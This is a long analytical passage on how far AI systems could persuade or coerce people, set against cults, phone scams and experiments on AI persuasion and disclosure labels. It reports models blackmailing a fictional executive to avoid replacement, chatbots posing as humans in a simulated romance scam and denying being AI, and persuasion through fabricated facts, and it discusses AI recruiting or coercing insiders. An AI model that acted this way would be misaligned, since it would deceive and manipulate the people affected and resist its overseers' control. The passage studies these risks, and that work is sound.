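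Jones, by contrast, had recruited in the United States for more than twenty years before most of his followers moved to Guyana. Most of the adults had joined what looked like a church, and the armed guards came later. In November 1978, gunmen from the settlement killed the visiting congressman Leo Ryan and four other people at a nearby airstrip. Within hours, Jones and over 900 of his followers were dead, most from poison.

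Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, notes that the Jonestown community had rehearsed the suicide several times, but doubts that everyone was willing. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and the youngest children died first. Citing Jonestown as 900 deaths by influence alone therefore overstates what Jones did with words, because about a third of the victims were too young to count as persuaded, and nobody knows how many of the adults would have refused if there had been no guards.

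Heaven's Gate members were by most accounts free to leave. Most of the group's early followers had left long before 1997. The 39 who died believed that they would reach a "level of existence above human", as Barker (2014) recounts in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*. Nobody guarded them, and they attacked no outsiders. Their deaths show that followers can stay loyal to the point of suicide without physical force. But the less committed members had had two decades to drop out, so the 39 were the remainder of a much larger group.

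Jones didn't go to the airstrip himself. He needed people who would shoot when he wanted them to and guards who would stay loyal. David Hume similarly argued in 1741 that a tyrant may drive his subjects by force but has to lead his soldiers by their opinions. An AI persuader has no gunmen, but Jones had none either when he started preaching. This kind of force results from influence, so obtaining it isn't a separate obstacle for an AI system that can already win followers.

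### Who joined the Unification Church, and who left

In the 1970s, many parents believed that the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, had brainwashed their adult children. The sociologist Eileen Barker tested this by following more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979, as she describes in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011). Ninety per cent didn't join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years.

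Of every 1,000 people who attended the workshops, about 100 joined the Church and fewer than 50 were still members two years later. The Church had fewer than 150 members in Britain, although its opponents imagined tens or even hundreds of thousands.

American results were similar. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter reported that of 104 people who started a 21-day sequence of workshops, 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who stayed for most of the workshops and then left. That fits Lofland and Stark's account of the same church, although only about nine people joined.

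Barker concluded that the Church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Critics reply that the recruitment rate is still remarkable, because the people who stayed often gave up careers to work as full-time missionaries. Both can be right, since a method that fails nine times in ten can build a movement if enough people come to the workshops, and the Church built one without locking anyone in. The people at the workshops had already accepted an invitation, so the rate among everyone members approached in the street must have been far lower.

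Some parents did use force to get their children out, paying "deprogrammers" to kidnap members and hold them until they gave up their beliefs. Barker found that these members frequently went back to the movement, more fanatical than before and less willing to trust their parents. She doesn't give a rate, and because she was studying members, she would have been less likely to notice kidnappings that worked. Still, confinement seems to have been an unreliable way to change people's loyalties.

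Force seems to matter more for keeping people than for attracting them. The Unification Church lost most of its British recruits within two years, whereas Jones kept hundreds of people, including some who wanted to leave, in a jungle settlement until they died. An AI persuader without guards would probably lose followers as the Church did. That would make it hard to hold a community together for years, but would matter much less for a plan that needs each person for a week.

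### Arrests by video call

Some criminals now confine people for days without going near them or locking them in. In a "digital arrest", callers pose as police officers or other officials, tell victims they are under arrest for an invented offence, and forbid them to go out without permission, as Connected to India explains in *Spate of 'digital arrest' crimes shake India*. The victims then pay to settle the case.

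India has had the most reports of this crime. The table's figures come from the Ministry of Home Affairs, which published them in *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). They cover digital arrests "and related cyber crimes", so not every case involved days of confinement. A crore is ten million.

| Year | Reported incidents | Losses (crore rupees) |
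|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | 91 |
| 2023 | 60,676 | 339 |
| 2024 | 123,672 | 1,936 |
| January–February 2025 | 17,718 | 210 |

The losses in 2024 were about $230 million, or a little under $2,000 per incident. As with the restaurant telephone hoax, nobody knows how many people hung up.

Individual victims can lose far more than the average. Callers watched a 62-year-old retiree near Mumbai over video for eight days and took 1.3 million rupees, roughly $15,000 (Assainar, *Navi Mumbai Cyber Fraud*, 2026). A couple in Bhopal stayed under "arrest" for nearly two months, and pawned jewellery and took out a loan to pay (Free Press Journal, *Bhopal Elderly Couple Kept Under 'Digital Arrest' For 2 Months*, 2026).

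Many victims are elderly, but not all of them seem easy to fool. Indian Masterminds lists the 82-year-old chairman of a large textile company, who lost 70 million rupees in two days, and a 72-year-old lawyer, who lost nearly 33 million. The lawyer's training evidently didn't protect her, even though the fraud depended on a false claim about the law.

Criminals do use some physical force in digital arrest scams, but mostly against the people making the calls. Open's *How Digital Arrest Scams Work* reports that Indian investigators trace about 45% of the operations to Southeast Asia, where criminals have trafficked people into scam centres. An AI system that could hold the same conversations would remove the need for captive callers.

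### Victims who hide themselves

In "virtual kidnapping", the victim disappears on a caller's instructions and the family pays a ransom, although nobody has abducted anyone. In December 2023, a 17-year-old Chinese exchange student vanished from his host family's home in Utah. Police at first thought he had been taken by force, but they found him alone in a tent about 25 miles away, convinced that he had to isolate himself because his family in China was under threat. His parents had already paid $80,000 (Fortune, *Chinese family pays $80,000 in Utah 'cyber kidnapping' case*, 2024). Police said that the callers in such cases watch their victims over video, and that victims obey because they fear for their families (WSOC-TV, *Missing Chinese exchange student found after 'cyber kidnapping,' police say*).

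A 21-year-old student in Hong Kong went further in 2026. Her father sent her HK$1.4 million (about $180,000), which went to the callers. She then flew alone to Thailand and staged photographs of her own abduction for a second demand. Thai police found her unhurt. They checked the hotel's cameras and found that no kidnapper had entered her room, according to 凤凰网's *21岁中国女留学生遭心理操控，诈骗父亲130万元！* (2026), a Chinese report on their investigation.

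She had attended anti-scam courses at her university (Lo, 2026, *Scammers posing as police dupe 42 mainland students in Hong Kong*). In the first three months of 2026, Hong Kong police received 164 reports of callers posing as mainland Chinese officials. Losses totalled HK$289 million, or about US$225,000 per report. This is more than a hundred times the Indian average for 2024, though the Indian category is broader.

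On the orders of people they had never met, these victims handed over money, left home and deceived their parents, and they lived in fear for days. Their obedience went well beyond the small favours in most persuasion experiments. But it doesn't amount to lasting commitment, because it depended on a false belief about who was giving the orders and what would happen if the victims refused.

### Why people believe a distant threat

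杭州网's *警惕！专盯留学生的"冒充公检法"诈骗* (2026), a report on frauds against overseas students, includes the account of a graduate student whom the Chinese press calls Xiao Zhang. His account shows how the parts of such a fraud support one another. Callers accused him of receiving stolen money, and a man in police uniform questioned him over video for hours. They knew his passport details and where he had travelled. They threatened him with prison if he told anyone, had him delete his social media apps, and made him report to them four times a day.

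The callers also acted as though they cared about him. One of them blamed himself for the supposed suicide of another victim and urged the student to speak up if he felt distressed. The callers didn't mention money for about two weeks. When they did, he wasn't suspicious, and he obtained two large sums from his parents under false pretences.

He then flew home to Beijing to clear his name. Real police officers told him they could find no case against him, but he concluded that the case was too secret for local officers to see. By then he could use the callers' story to explain away almost any evidence against it. Even while at the police station, he kept contacting the callers. He began to doubt them only after they had stopped replying and several officers had told him it was a fraud.

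On the second day, a man with a false police badge came to his building to meet him, so his case wasn't entirely remote. The callers evidently thought a visit was worth the cost and the risk of arrest, which is some evidence that physical presence helps. But the Utah student and the woman in Thailand obeyed without any reported visit, so physical presence isn't always necessary.

Apparent state power, knowledge of the victim, isolation and urgency made the threat believable. An AI system that users know is a machine would lack apparent state power but could supply much of the rest.

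| What makes the threat believable | Would a known AI system lack it? |
|---|---|
| Apparent state power | Mostly, unless it works for a real authority or has a human helper who poses as an official |
| Knowledge of the victim | No, especially if the victim has confided in it |
| Isolation | Partly, since it can urge secrecy but can't keep visitors away |
| Urgency | No, if it can credibly set a deadline |

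Most digital arrest scams would fail without the threat of physical force. Victims feared arrest, prison or an attack on their families, and believed the threats because real police officers do arrest people. India's Supreme Court ordered a nationwide investigation after callers forged its orders, and its judges condemned the misuse of the courts' name and seal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Apex Court Hands CBI Nationwide Probe of $335 Million Digital Arrest Scams*. A chatbot that disclosed it was a chatbot probably couldn't convince people that they were under arrest.

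Blackmail can work without physical force or a pretence of official authority. The victim only has to believe that the blackmailer has a damaging secret and can release it, and an AI agent with access to someone's email could prove both. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, several models threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. No real person received the threat, so the simulations can't show how many people would give in. Knowing that the blackmailer was a machine would do little to weaken the threat, and might even strengthen it if the victim thought that software couldn't feel pity.

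Unlike a guard with a rifle, a distant threat works only on people who believe it. India's government has played warnings to telephone users several times a day, and an official quoted in ThePrint's *After 465% spike in 2024, MHA data shows digital arrest scams are* (2026) credits such campaigns with a two-thirds fall in losses in 2025. The size of the fall is uncertain because ThePrint's count of 17,264 cases for the whole year is lower than the ministry's earlier count for January and February alone, so either the definitions differ or one count is wrong. Warnings don't protect everyone, as the case of the student with anti-scam training shows, and they would do even less against blackmail when the secret is real.

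### Whether a threat is persuasion

India's chief justice called the frauds "robbery and dacoity", according to NDTV. Dacoity is the Indian legal term for gang robbery, so he was describing them as theft by force, although the callers used only words and images. Researchers' definitions differ similarly, with some leaving out threats that others include.

The same disagreement confuses debates about "superpersuasion", meaning persuasion beyond what any human can do. Some people take the word to mean ordinary talk that somehow makes the listener agree, and find the idea absurd, while others include blackmail, bribery and deception, and find it almost obvious. The two groups may agree about what an AI system could do.

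Bribery is harder to classify. In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by what happens if the person refuses. Refusing a threat leaves the person worse off than if nobody had made it, while refusing a bribe normally leaves them no worse off than before. An honest offer of money is therefore close to Binder's view of persuasion as showing people that something is in their interests. But the payment creates the interest, and the person may take the money while still thinking the act is wrong.

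If persuasion means changing minds by talk alone, the claim to test is that an AI system could win people over as Applewhite did. Heaven's Gate is good evidence for this, the children of Jonestown should not be counted, and digital arrests are relevant only for the false beliefs they create. A broader definition, using communication to get people to act, also includes threats and bribes. That makes the claim easier to satisfy and adds criminals who work by telephone to the reference class, alongside cult leaders.

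Either definition works if one applies it to both humans and AIs. A sceptic who counts the obedience Jones got from his guards as human influence, but rules out blackmail by an AI, overstates the gap between human and AI influence. The opposite mistake is to count blackmail as persuasion and then conclude that an AI could talk anyone into sincere devotion.

Developers are safer testing against the broader definition, because a stolen file does the same damage whether the engineer who copied it was converted, paid or afraid. Experiments on opinion change don't measure the risk of such a theft. The motive still affects what happens next, since a convert may go on helping for years, while an engineer who acts out of fear has a strong reason to call the police once it seems safe.

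## Whether a persuader needs human credibility

A convert who keeps helping for years probably has to believe that the leader is sincere, while someone who helps out of fear or for pay doesn't. People judge sincerity partly from what they know about a speaker's life, and when they know the speaker is a machine, there is no such life to consider.

### What makes a speaker credible

Suppose a village doctor says that the local well is safe. Her neighbours can check her record from thirty years in the village. Her patients would leave if she turned out to be wrong. She also shares their risk, since she drinks from the same well. If some of them still doubt her, she can drink a glass of the water in front of them, which would be foolish if she were lying.

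In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that because language makes lying easy, humans evolved to discount speakers who don't back up their words with acts that a liar would avoid. He called these acts credibility-enhancing displays. For example, someone who says a blue mushroom is good to eat can show that they believe it by eating one. This is convincing because a liar who thought the mushroom was poisonous would be risking harm, though an honest speaker loses nothing.

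Henrich applied the theory to religion, where followers can't check most claims directly. Fasting and celibacy make little sense for a priest who doesn't believe. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues cite surveys in which people were more likely to be religious if they had grown up around adults who acted on their faith. But devout families also put more pressure on children to believe, so the surveys can't show that the displays caused the belief.

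Visible sacrifice by a leader may help a movement, but it isn't always necessary. Marshall Applewhite underwent castration, as did several of his male followers, and he died alongside them. Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, by contrast, whose followers built a commune in Oregon in the 1980s, acquired more than 90 Rolls-Royces while they worked without wages.

### What a machine could stake

A chatbot can't fast or go to prison for its beliefs. It can tell users that it has suffered for its beliefs, but it could make that claim just as easily if it were false.

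Money is a more promising source of credibility. AI agents can already pay people, so one could promise a user $500 if its advice turns out to be wrong. If the operator would have to pay, the promise shows the operator's confidence in the system, much as a guarantee shows a manufacturer's confidence in a car. That might be enough to sell an investment. It would be less useful for founding a religion, because nobody can check whether claims about the afterlife are wrong.

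Payments can also mislead. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around investment-romance scams, in which a fraudster befriends someone online and then steers them towards a fake investment. Victims can often withdraw some early "winnings" as real money, which makes the investment look genuine. Under Henrich's theory, a display is informative only if a liar would lose by making it. A fraudster who pays out $200 to steal $20,000 still profits, so the payment isn't evidence of honesty.

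An AI persuader could also benefit from its followers' sacrifices. A newcomer might never see the system risk anything but could meet people who had left their jobs for it, although the first follower would have no such example. In the Hindu procession in Mauritius, people who walked beside the pierced devotees gave more to the temple than the devotees did, which suggests that the sacrifices of fellow believers can be persuasive.

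### Robot preachers

Jackson and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a machine's lack of credibility weakens religious commitment. They compared human preachers with robots in two temples, then compared human and AI authorship of a written sermon online.

| Setting | People | How people ended up with a machine or a human | Commitment with the machine | Commitment with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
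| Buddhist temple, Kyoto | 398 visitors | They visited one of two neighbouring buildings | 68% donated | 80% donated |
| Taoist temple, Singapore | 239 visitors | The researchers randomly chose which days had the robot | Average donation about 27% lower | Comparison group |
| Online, Christians | 274 | The researchers randomly assigned each person a label for the same sermon | 5.41 out of 10 | 6.41 out of 10 |

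The Kyoto temple has a robot called Mindar, which resembles the Buddhist deity of mercy and gives a 25-minute sermon with special effects. Jackson and colleagues paid visitors 1,000 yen (about $8) to fill in a survey and let them give some of it to the temple. Visitors rated Mindar's credibility at 3.12 out of 5 and the human preacher's at 3.51. But the two preachers gave different sermons, and 39% of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62% of the human's. The gap in donations between the two audiences remained after Jackson and colleagues adjusted for religious belief and earlier donations, though other differences between the audiences may explain some of it.

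In Singapore, the robot and the human gave the same sermon. On a five-point credibility scale, the robot scored 1.15 points lower than the human, and the temple scored 0.80 points lower on days when it used the robot. Visitors on those days were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. However, the study lasted only two weeks, so it in effect compared about a dozen days. Other differences between those days, such as the weather or a large donor, could have affected the result more than the number of visitors suggests.

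Neither temple study separates the effect of being a machine from the effect of poor delivery. A robot with a flat voice and stiff gestures might put people off just as a dull human would. Jackson and colleagues could have checked this by also testing a clumsy human preacher or a recording of a good one.

Differences in delivery can't explain the online study's result, because everyone read the same text. People who believed an AI had written it expected to feel one point (about 0.4 standard deviations) less committed to their faith if they heard it in church. This is the best evidence that the label itself matters, but the outcome was hypothetical, and the instructions for the AI group stressed that the technology was new. The study also took place before the release of ChatGPT, when a sermon written by a machine would have seemed much stranger than it does now.

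But once Jackson and colleagues adjusted for how people rated the author's mind, credibility and likability, the AI label was associated with *higher* commitment, which they suggest might reflect novelty. If so, the disadvantage could grow as AI sermons become ordinary. It could also shrink as people get used to them, and a single exposure can't show which is more likely.

The online study doesn't show that Henrich's mechanism caused the gap either. The AI author scored 3.2 points lower on credibility and 3.5 points lower on likability, so people may just have disliked the idea of AI writing a sermon. None of the three studies included people who heard no sermon, so the title's claim that robot preachers "undermine" commitment is too strong. A robot's sermon might still have increased commitment, but by less than a human's.

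Even taken at face value, the effects are moderate. Mindar's audience was 85% as likely to donate as the human preacher's, although Mindar can't answer a question and had done nothing for anyone in the audience. This somewhat supports the view that human credibility helps a persuader, but not that persuasion fails without it.

### Machines that pass as human

A machine that people mistake for a human can claim to have made sacrifices and to have a reputation to protect, so it avoids the credibility problem until somebody discovers that it is a machine.

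Gressel and colleagues tested this in a simulated scam in early 2025 and first posted the paper that December. They told 22 people that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each of them would text two partners for a week. They didn't say that one partner was an AI, or that both were following plans based on scammers' manuals.

The AI partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers gave it a human biography (for women, a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai) and told it never to reveal that it was an AI. Software added typing errors, split up long messages and delayed replies. When the AI forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the excuse.

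In *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), participants rated their trust in the AI at an average of 3.78 out of 5 after a week, and their trust in the human at 3.31. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Each partner also asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

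The result for installations is weaker than the percentages suggest, because ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. A gap of that size meets the usual standard for ruling out chance only if all four also installed the AI's app. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked people to try an app it said it had written, which sounds more like asking a friend for a favour.

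The press also made the human competition sound stronger than it was. Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, and Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers*, refers to a "human scammer". According to the study, the human partners came from a university and had six hours of training. They texted participants as part of their regular jobs, whereas the AI could reply all day and restart conversations that had gone quiet. Participants sent the AI well over twice as many messages as they sent the human.

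The experiment nevertheless shows that an AI can gain a person's trust over a week without a body or a real human history. It can't show how much the false identity contributed, because nobody talked to the same AI knowing it was an AI. One participant called it "a very good listener", which people also say about chatbots that are openly identified as AI.

Human scammers don't have much genuine credibility either. Asyalı (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, found that scam manuals teach workers specific tactics for winning trust and commitment. The people Gressel and colleagues interviewed described personas invented to seem financially independent, such as a successful woman in the beauty industry. Setting up a profile often involved buying someone's identity for $70 to $100. These frauds are part of the record of human persuasion, and an AI system could use the same false names.

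Developers could make this harder by training models to admit that they are machines. In Gressel's 2025 tests, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic denied it or avoided the question all 300 times. Greenberg reports that in newer tests, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted to being AI when told that deceiving people was unethical. But when someone just asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it at all. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance-scam conversations. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, rather than just the harmless-looking friendship that comes first.

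### How long a disguise lasts

Only one of the 22 participants worked out unaided that a partner was an AI. Once the researchers revealed that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The participants had apparently noticed enough clues but had no reason to connect them. Even a general warning that some accounts are machines might therefore help people identify many of them.

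If one person in 22 saw through the disguise each week, about 9% would still believe in it after a year. That rate is based on a single person, and it might fall over time, because several participants dismissed their early doubts. Still, a disguise is better suited to a two-month fraud than to a movement lasting two decades.

It also works better on isolated victims than on a group. Among 100 followers, at the same rate, there is about a 99% chance that at least one sees through the disguise in the first week, and that person can tell the others. A leader who never appears in person would also have to explain why, though the scam workers said they used face-swapping software for short video calls.

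Discovering that a persuader is an AI may not end the relationship, since many people become attached to chatbots they know are machines. Gressel and colleagues recorded participants' shock ("I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," one said) but didn't measure how much they trusted the AI afterwards.

### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The users hadn't agreed to be in a study. The researchers' short write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers four months of comments on 1,061 posts.

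The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The first received only the post, and its comments earned deltas 17% of the time. The second also received a guess at the post author's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's earlier posts, and its comments earned deltas 18% of the time. The third was trained on comments that had previously won deltas, and its comments earned them 9% of the time. Human comments earned them 3% of the time. Imitating the forum's successful writers therefore worked about half as well as letting the models write in their own way.

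These figures probably overstate the AI's advantage. The researchers discarded 583 posts, more than half the total, because somebody had since deleted them. If people were more likely to delete a post after an unproductive argument, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The human average also includes hasty comments, whereas software chose each AI comment from 16 drafts. However, the personalised version did better than 98% of the forum's experts, who were frequent commenters with at least 30 deltas already, and this partly answers the objection about hasty comments.

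A delta is also a public gesture that takes little sacrifice, and nobody followed up to check whether opinions had really changed. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts' invented identities included a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, as well as the rape victim and the trauma counsellor. Such identities are false claims to the record and shared fate that a machine lacks, but the researchers didn't compare comments with and without them.

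According to the write-up, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. Reddit's spam filters, however, eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a repost of a 404 Media report. Platforms may therefore be able to catch concealed AI that readers miss, though these filters look for spam rather than AI.

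The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. They objected that the researchers had broken the forum's rules and manipulated people without their consent. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators also objected to the researchers adding personalisation without a further ethics review. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the study's importance justified it. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting. The University of Zurich gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal.

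Reddit then threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand but couldn't enforce them (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university also promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

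The moderators pointed to OpenAI's method as more acceptable. OpenAI had tested its models on a saved copy of the forum, without posting anything. That avoids deceiving users, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind.

The dispute also shows that concealment can harm people who had no part in it. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they were talking to people. If they don't, a rape victim who posts there may have to prove that she is a real person.

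### Trust earned by useful answers

An AI system can build a track record without pretending to be human. Someone who asks an assistant for help with spreadsheets and recipes every day quickly finds out whether its answers work. After a year, that person may have more evidence about the assistant's reliability than about most colleagues'.

Such a record is less informative about subjects where the user can't check the answers. Suppose that of 100 assistants, 60 are reliable and honest, 30 are often wrong, and 10 are reliable when users can check but push their operator's agenda when they can't. A user who has tested one of them for a year and found no mistakes can rule out the 30. That raises the chance that the assistant is honest from 60% to 86%, but it also raises the chance that it has a hidden agenda from 10% to 14%. More correct answers on subjects the user can check, such as spreadsheets,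 won't lower the chance of a hidden agenda.

Bernard Madoff's fraud worked similarly. For years, his clients received steady returns on paper and could withdraw their money when they asked. Each withdrawal made him seem honest, though it showed only that he had enough cash that day. He had invented the trades, and most clients had no way to check them.

People may also think an assistant has been right more often than it has. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that some of the facts that make chatbots persuasive are fabricated. A listener who checks none of them could feel well informed and trust the chatbot more next time. Similarly, in the study of consistently wrong assistants, people who received no feedback hardly lowered their trust.

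It is less certain that trust gained by helping with recipes carries over to religion. Eugene Torres's trust in ChatGPT did carry over, but millions of people have used it for spreadsheets without coming to believe they live in a false world. In the eight-week study of covert persuasion, ordinary use of a chatbot barely changed people's views on universal basic income. That suggests usefulness alone doesn't make people adopt an assistant's politics, although the subject may rarely have come up in their chats.

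A better test would give people an assistant for several months, let them check its answers to practical questions, and then have it argue for a position on a moral or religious question. A comparison group would hear the same argument from an unfamiliar assistant. If the familiar assistant persuaded no more people than the unfamiliar one, its record on practical questions would be a poor substitute for human credibility on the subjects where cult leaders had most influence.

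An assistant's track record also differs from a person's because it belongs to a product name. The village doctor who vouches for the well today is the same person who treated her neighbours last year. A company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, or give it new instructions, while keeping the name and chat history the same. The company could therefore earn trust with an honest system and then use that trust to persuade people with a different one.

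## Whether people discount a persuader they know is a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer chatbots in the European Union to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, as Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr explain in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The duty covers this identity disclosure. Intent disclosure means also telling users that the system is trying to persuade them, and of what.

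If people discount what machines tell them, telling them that a persuader is an AI should make it less persuasive. Researchers have tested this by keeping the message the same and changing only what people believe about its source.

### One message, three labels

The simplest test uses a written message that readers can't reply to. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

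The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Most readers therefore learned something new from the AI label, but it didn't make the message noticeably less persuasive.

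A small penalty is still possible. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the AI and human labels extends to 2.89 points, or nearly 30% of the average shift. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped the people who hadn't believed their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants also reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. Party, education, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI made no significant difference.

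The design may also have favoured the AI. Both labels included the word "expert", which could have offset any distrust of machines. According to an earlier version of the paper by Gallegos and colleagues, the researchers chose little-discussed policies so that people would be open to persuasion, and collected the data in July 2024. People with stronger views on a subject, or with two more years' experience of AI, might respond differently.

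### One chatbot, described as a machine or a person

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no significant difference in persuasion between people told that they were talking to an AI and people told that they were talking to an "expert". This was in a conversation, where the source might matter more because people have to decide how to treat whoever is replying. The 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief that they held, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by 5.

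Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It was more than 500,000 to 1 in favour of a model without the labels. But the other model had six extra terms, for the label, the chatbot's tone and their possible interactions with each other and with the type of belief. Spread evenly over those six terms, the figure is about 9 to 1 for each, which is good evidence against a label effect but far from proof.

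The "expert" label was also ambiguous. In that group, 45% later wrote something showing they thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. But Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the finding applies to this kind of debunking and doesn't mean the source never matters.

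A similar experiment soon found a case where it did. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people in the US and UK who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 that each person believed. The researchers told one group they were talking to an AI and another that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human partner believable, they delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

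Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to find a machine more neutral and less of a threat to their pride. Participants rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening. They also didn't report arguing back less with the AI, although Tomaino's experiments would lead one to expect that they would.

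The size of the gap is doubtful, because the researchers excluded 87 people who suspected that their "human" partner wasn't human. About 180 remained, and people who believe a cover story may be easier to persuade in general. If the excluded people had moved by 7 points, like the AI group, the average for everyone who heard the cover story would have been about 11 points instead of 13. If they hadn't moved at all, it would have been about 9, only 2 points more than in the AI group.

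Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and that attitudes to AI had worsened since Boissin's study. Nobody has tested either explanation. In both experiments, a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs in people who knew it was a chatbot, but the results differ on how much more it could achieve by pretending to be human.

### A label on a chatbot that everyone recognises

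Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is the closest to what the EU requires. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed a policy with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for one side. The survey described the conversation as outreach from a campaign. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card explaining that their partner was an AI and not a person, which stayed up for at least ten seconds, and then a banner throughout the chat. The third group's card also included a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions.

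Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with identity disclosure, and 6.3 when the card disclosed intent too.

The first two figures look the same, but a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used equivalence testing. They decided beforehand to treat an effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. They then ran one test to rule out that the label lowered persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and another to rule out that it raised persuasion by that much. If the data pass both tests, the true effect probably lies between the two limits, and researchers call the conditions equivalent.

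This means checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits between the limits. The estimated effect was 0.06 points, and the interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, well within them. The label could still have removed about a sixth of the chatbot's effect. The 3.7-point limit is also 29% of the shift without disclosure, so a label that removed a quarter of the chatbot's influence would count as making no practical difference.

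A bigger limitation is that 98–99% of people in every group, including the one that saw no label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that hadn't been there. The label could therefore inform at most about 2% of participants. Even if it had made all of them immune to persuasion, the average shift would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point. So the experiment shows that labelling an obvious chatbot has very little effect, but it can't show how people would have responded if they had believed the chatbot was human. Gallegos's and Boissin's experiments are better evidence on that.

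Intent disclosure told people something they didn't already know. It reduced persuasion by about half, and the estimated effect was protective on all 60 policies in the study. People who saw it reported more silent counterarguing, found the conversation more manipulative, and wanted heavier penalties for the campaign. But the card revealed several things at once, including that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, which may have annoyed people more than the purpose itself did. Still, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly found that people who came to see a model as politically biased were less persuaded by it. People seem to discount a machine much more when they know it has an agenda than when they know only that it is a machine.

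### Vaguer warnings about flattery

A warning about a chatbot's behaviour doesn't always work as well as that card did. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no banner above the chat, and the rest saw one of three. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the strongest also said that this could harm relationships and well-being.

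The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two stronger banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't significantly change whether people thought they had been in the right or wanted to make amends.

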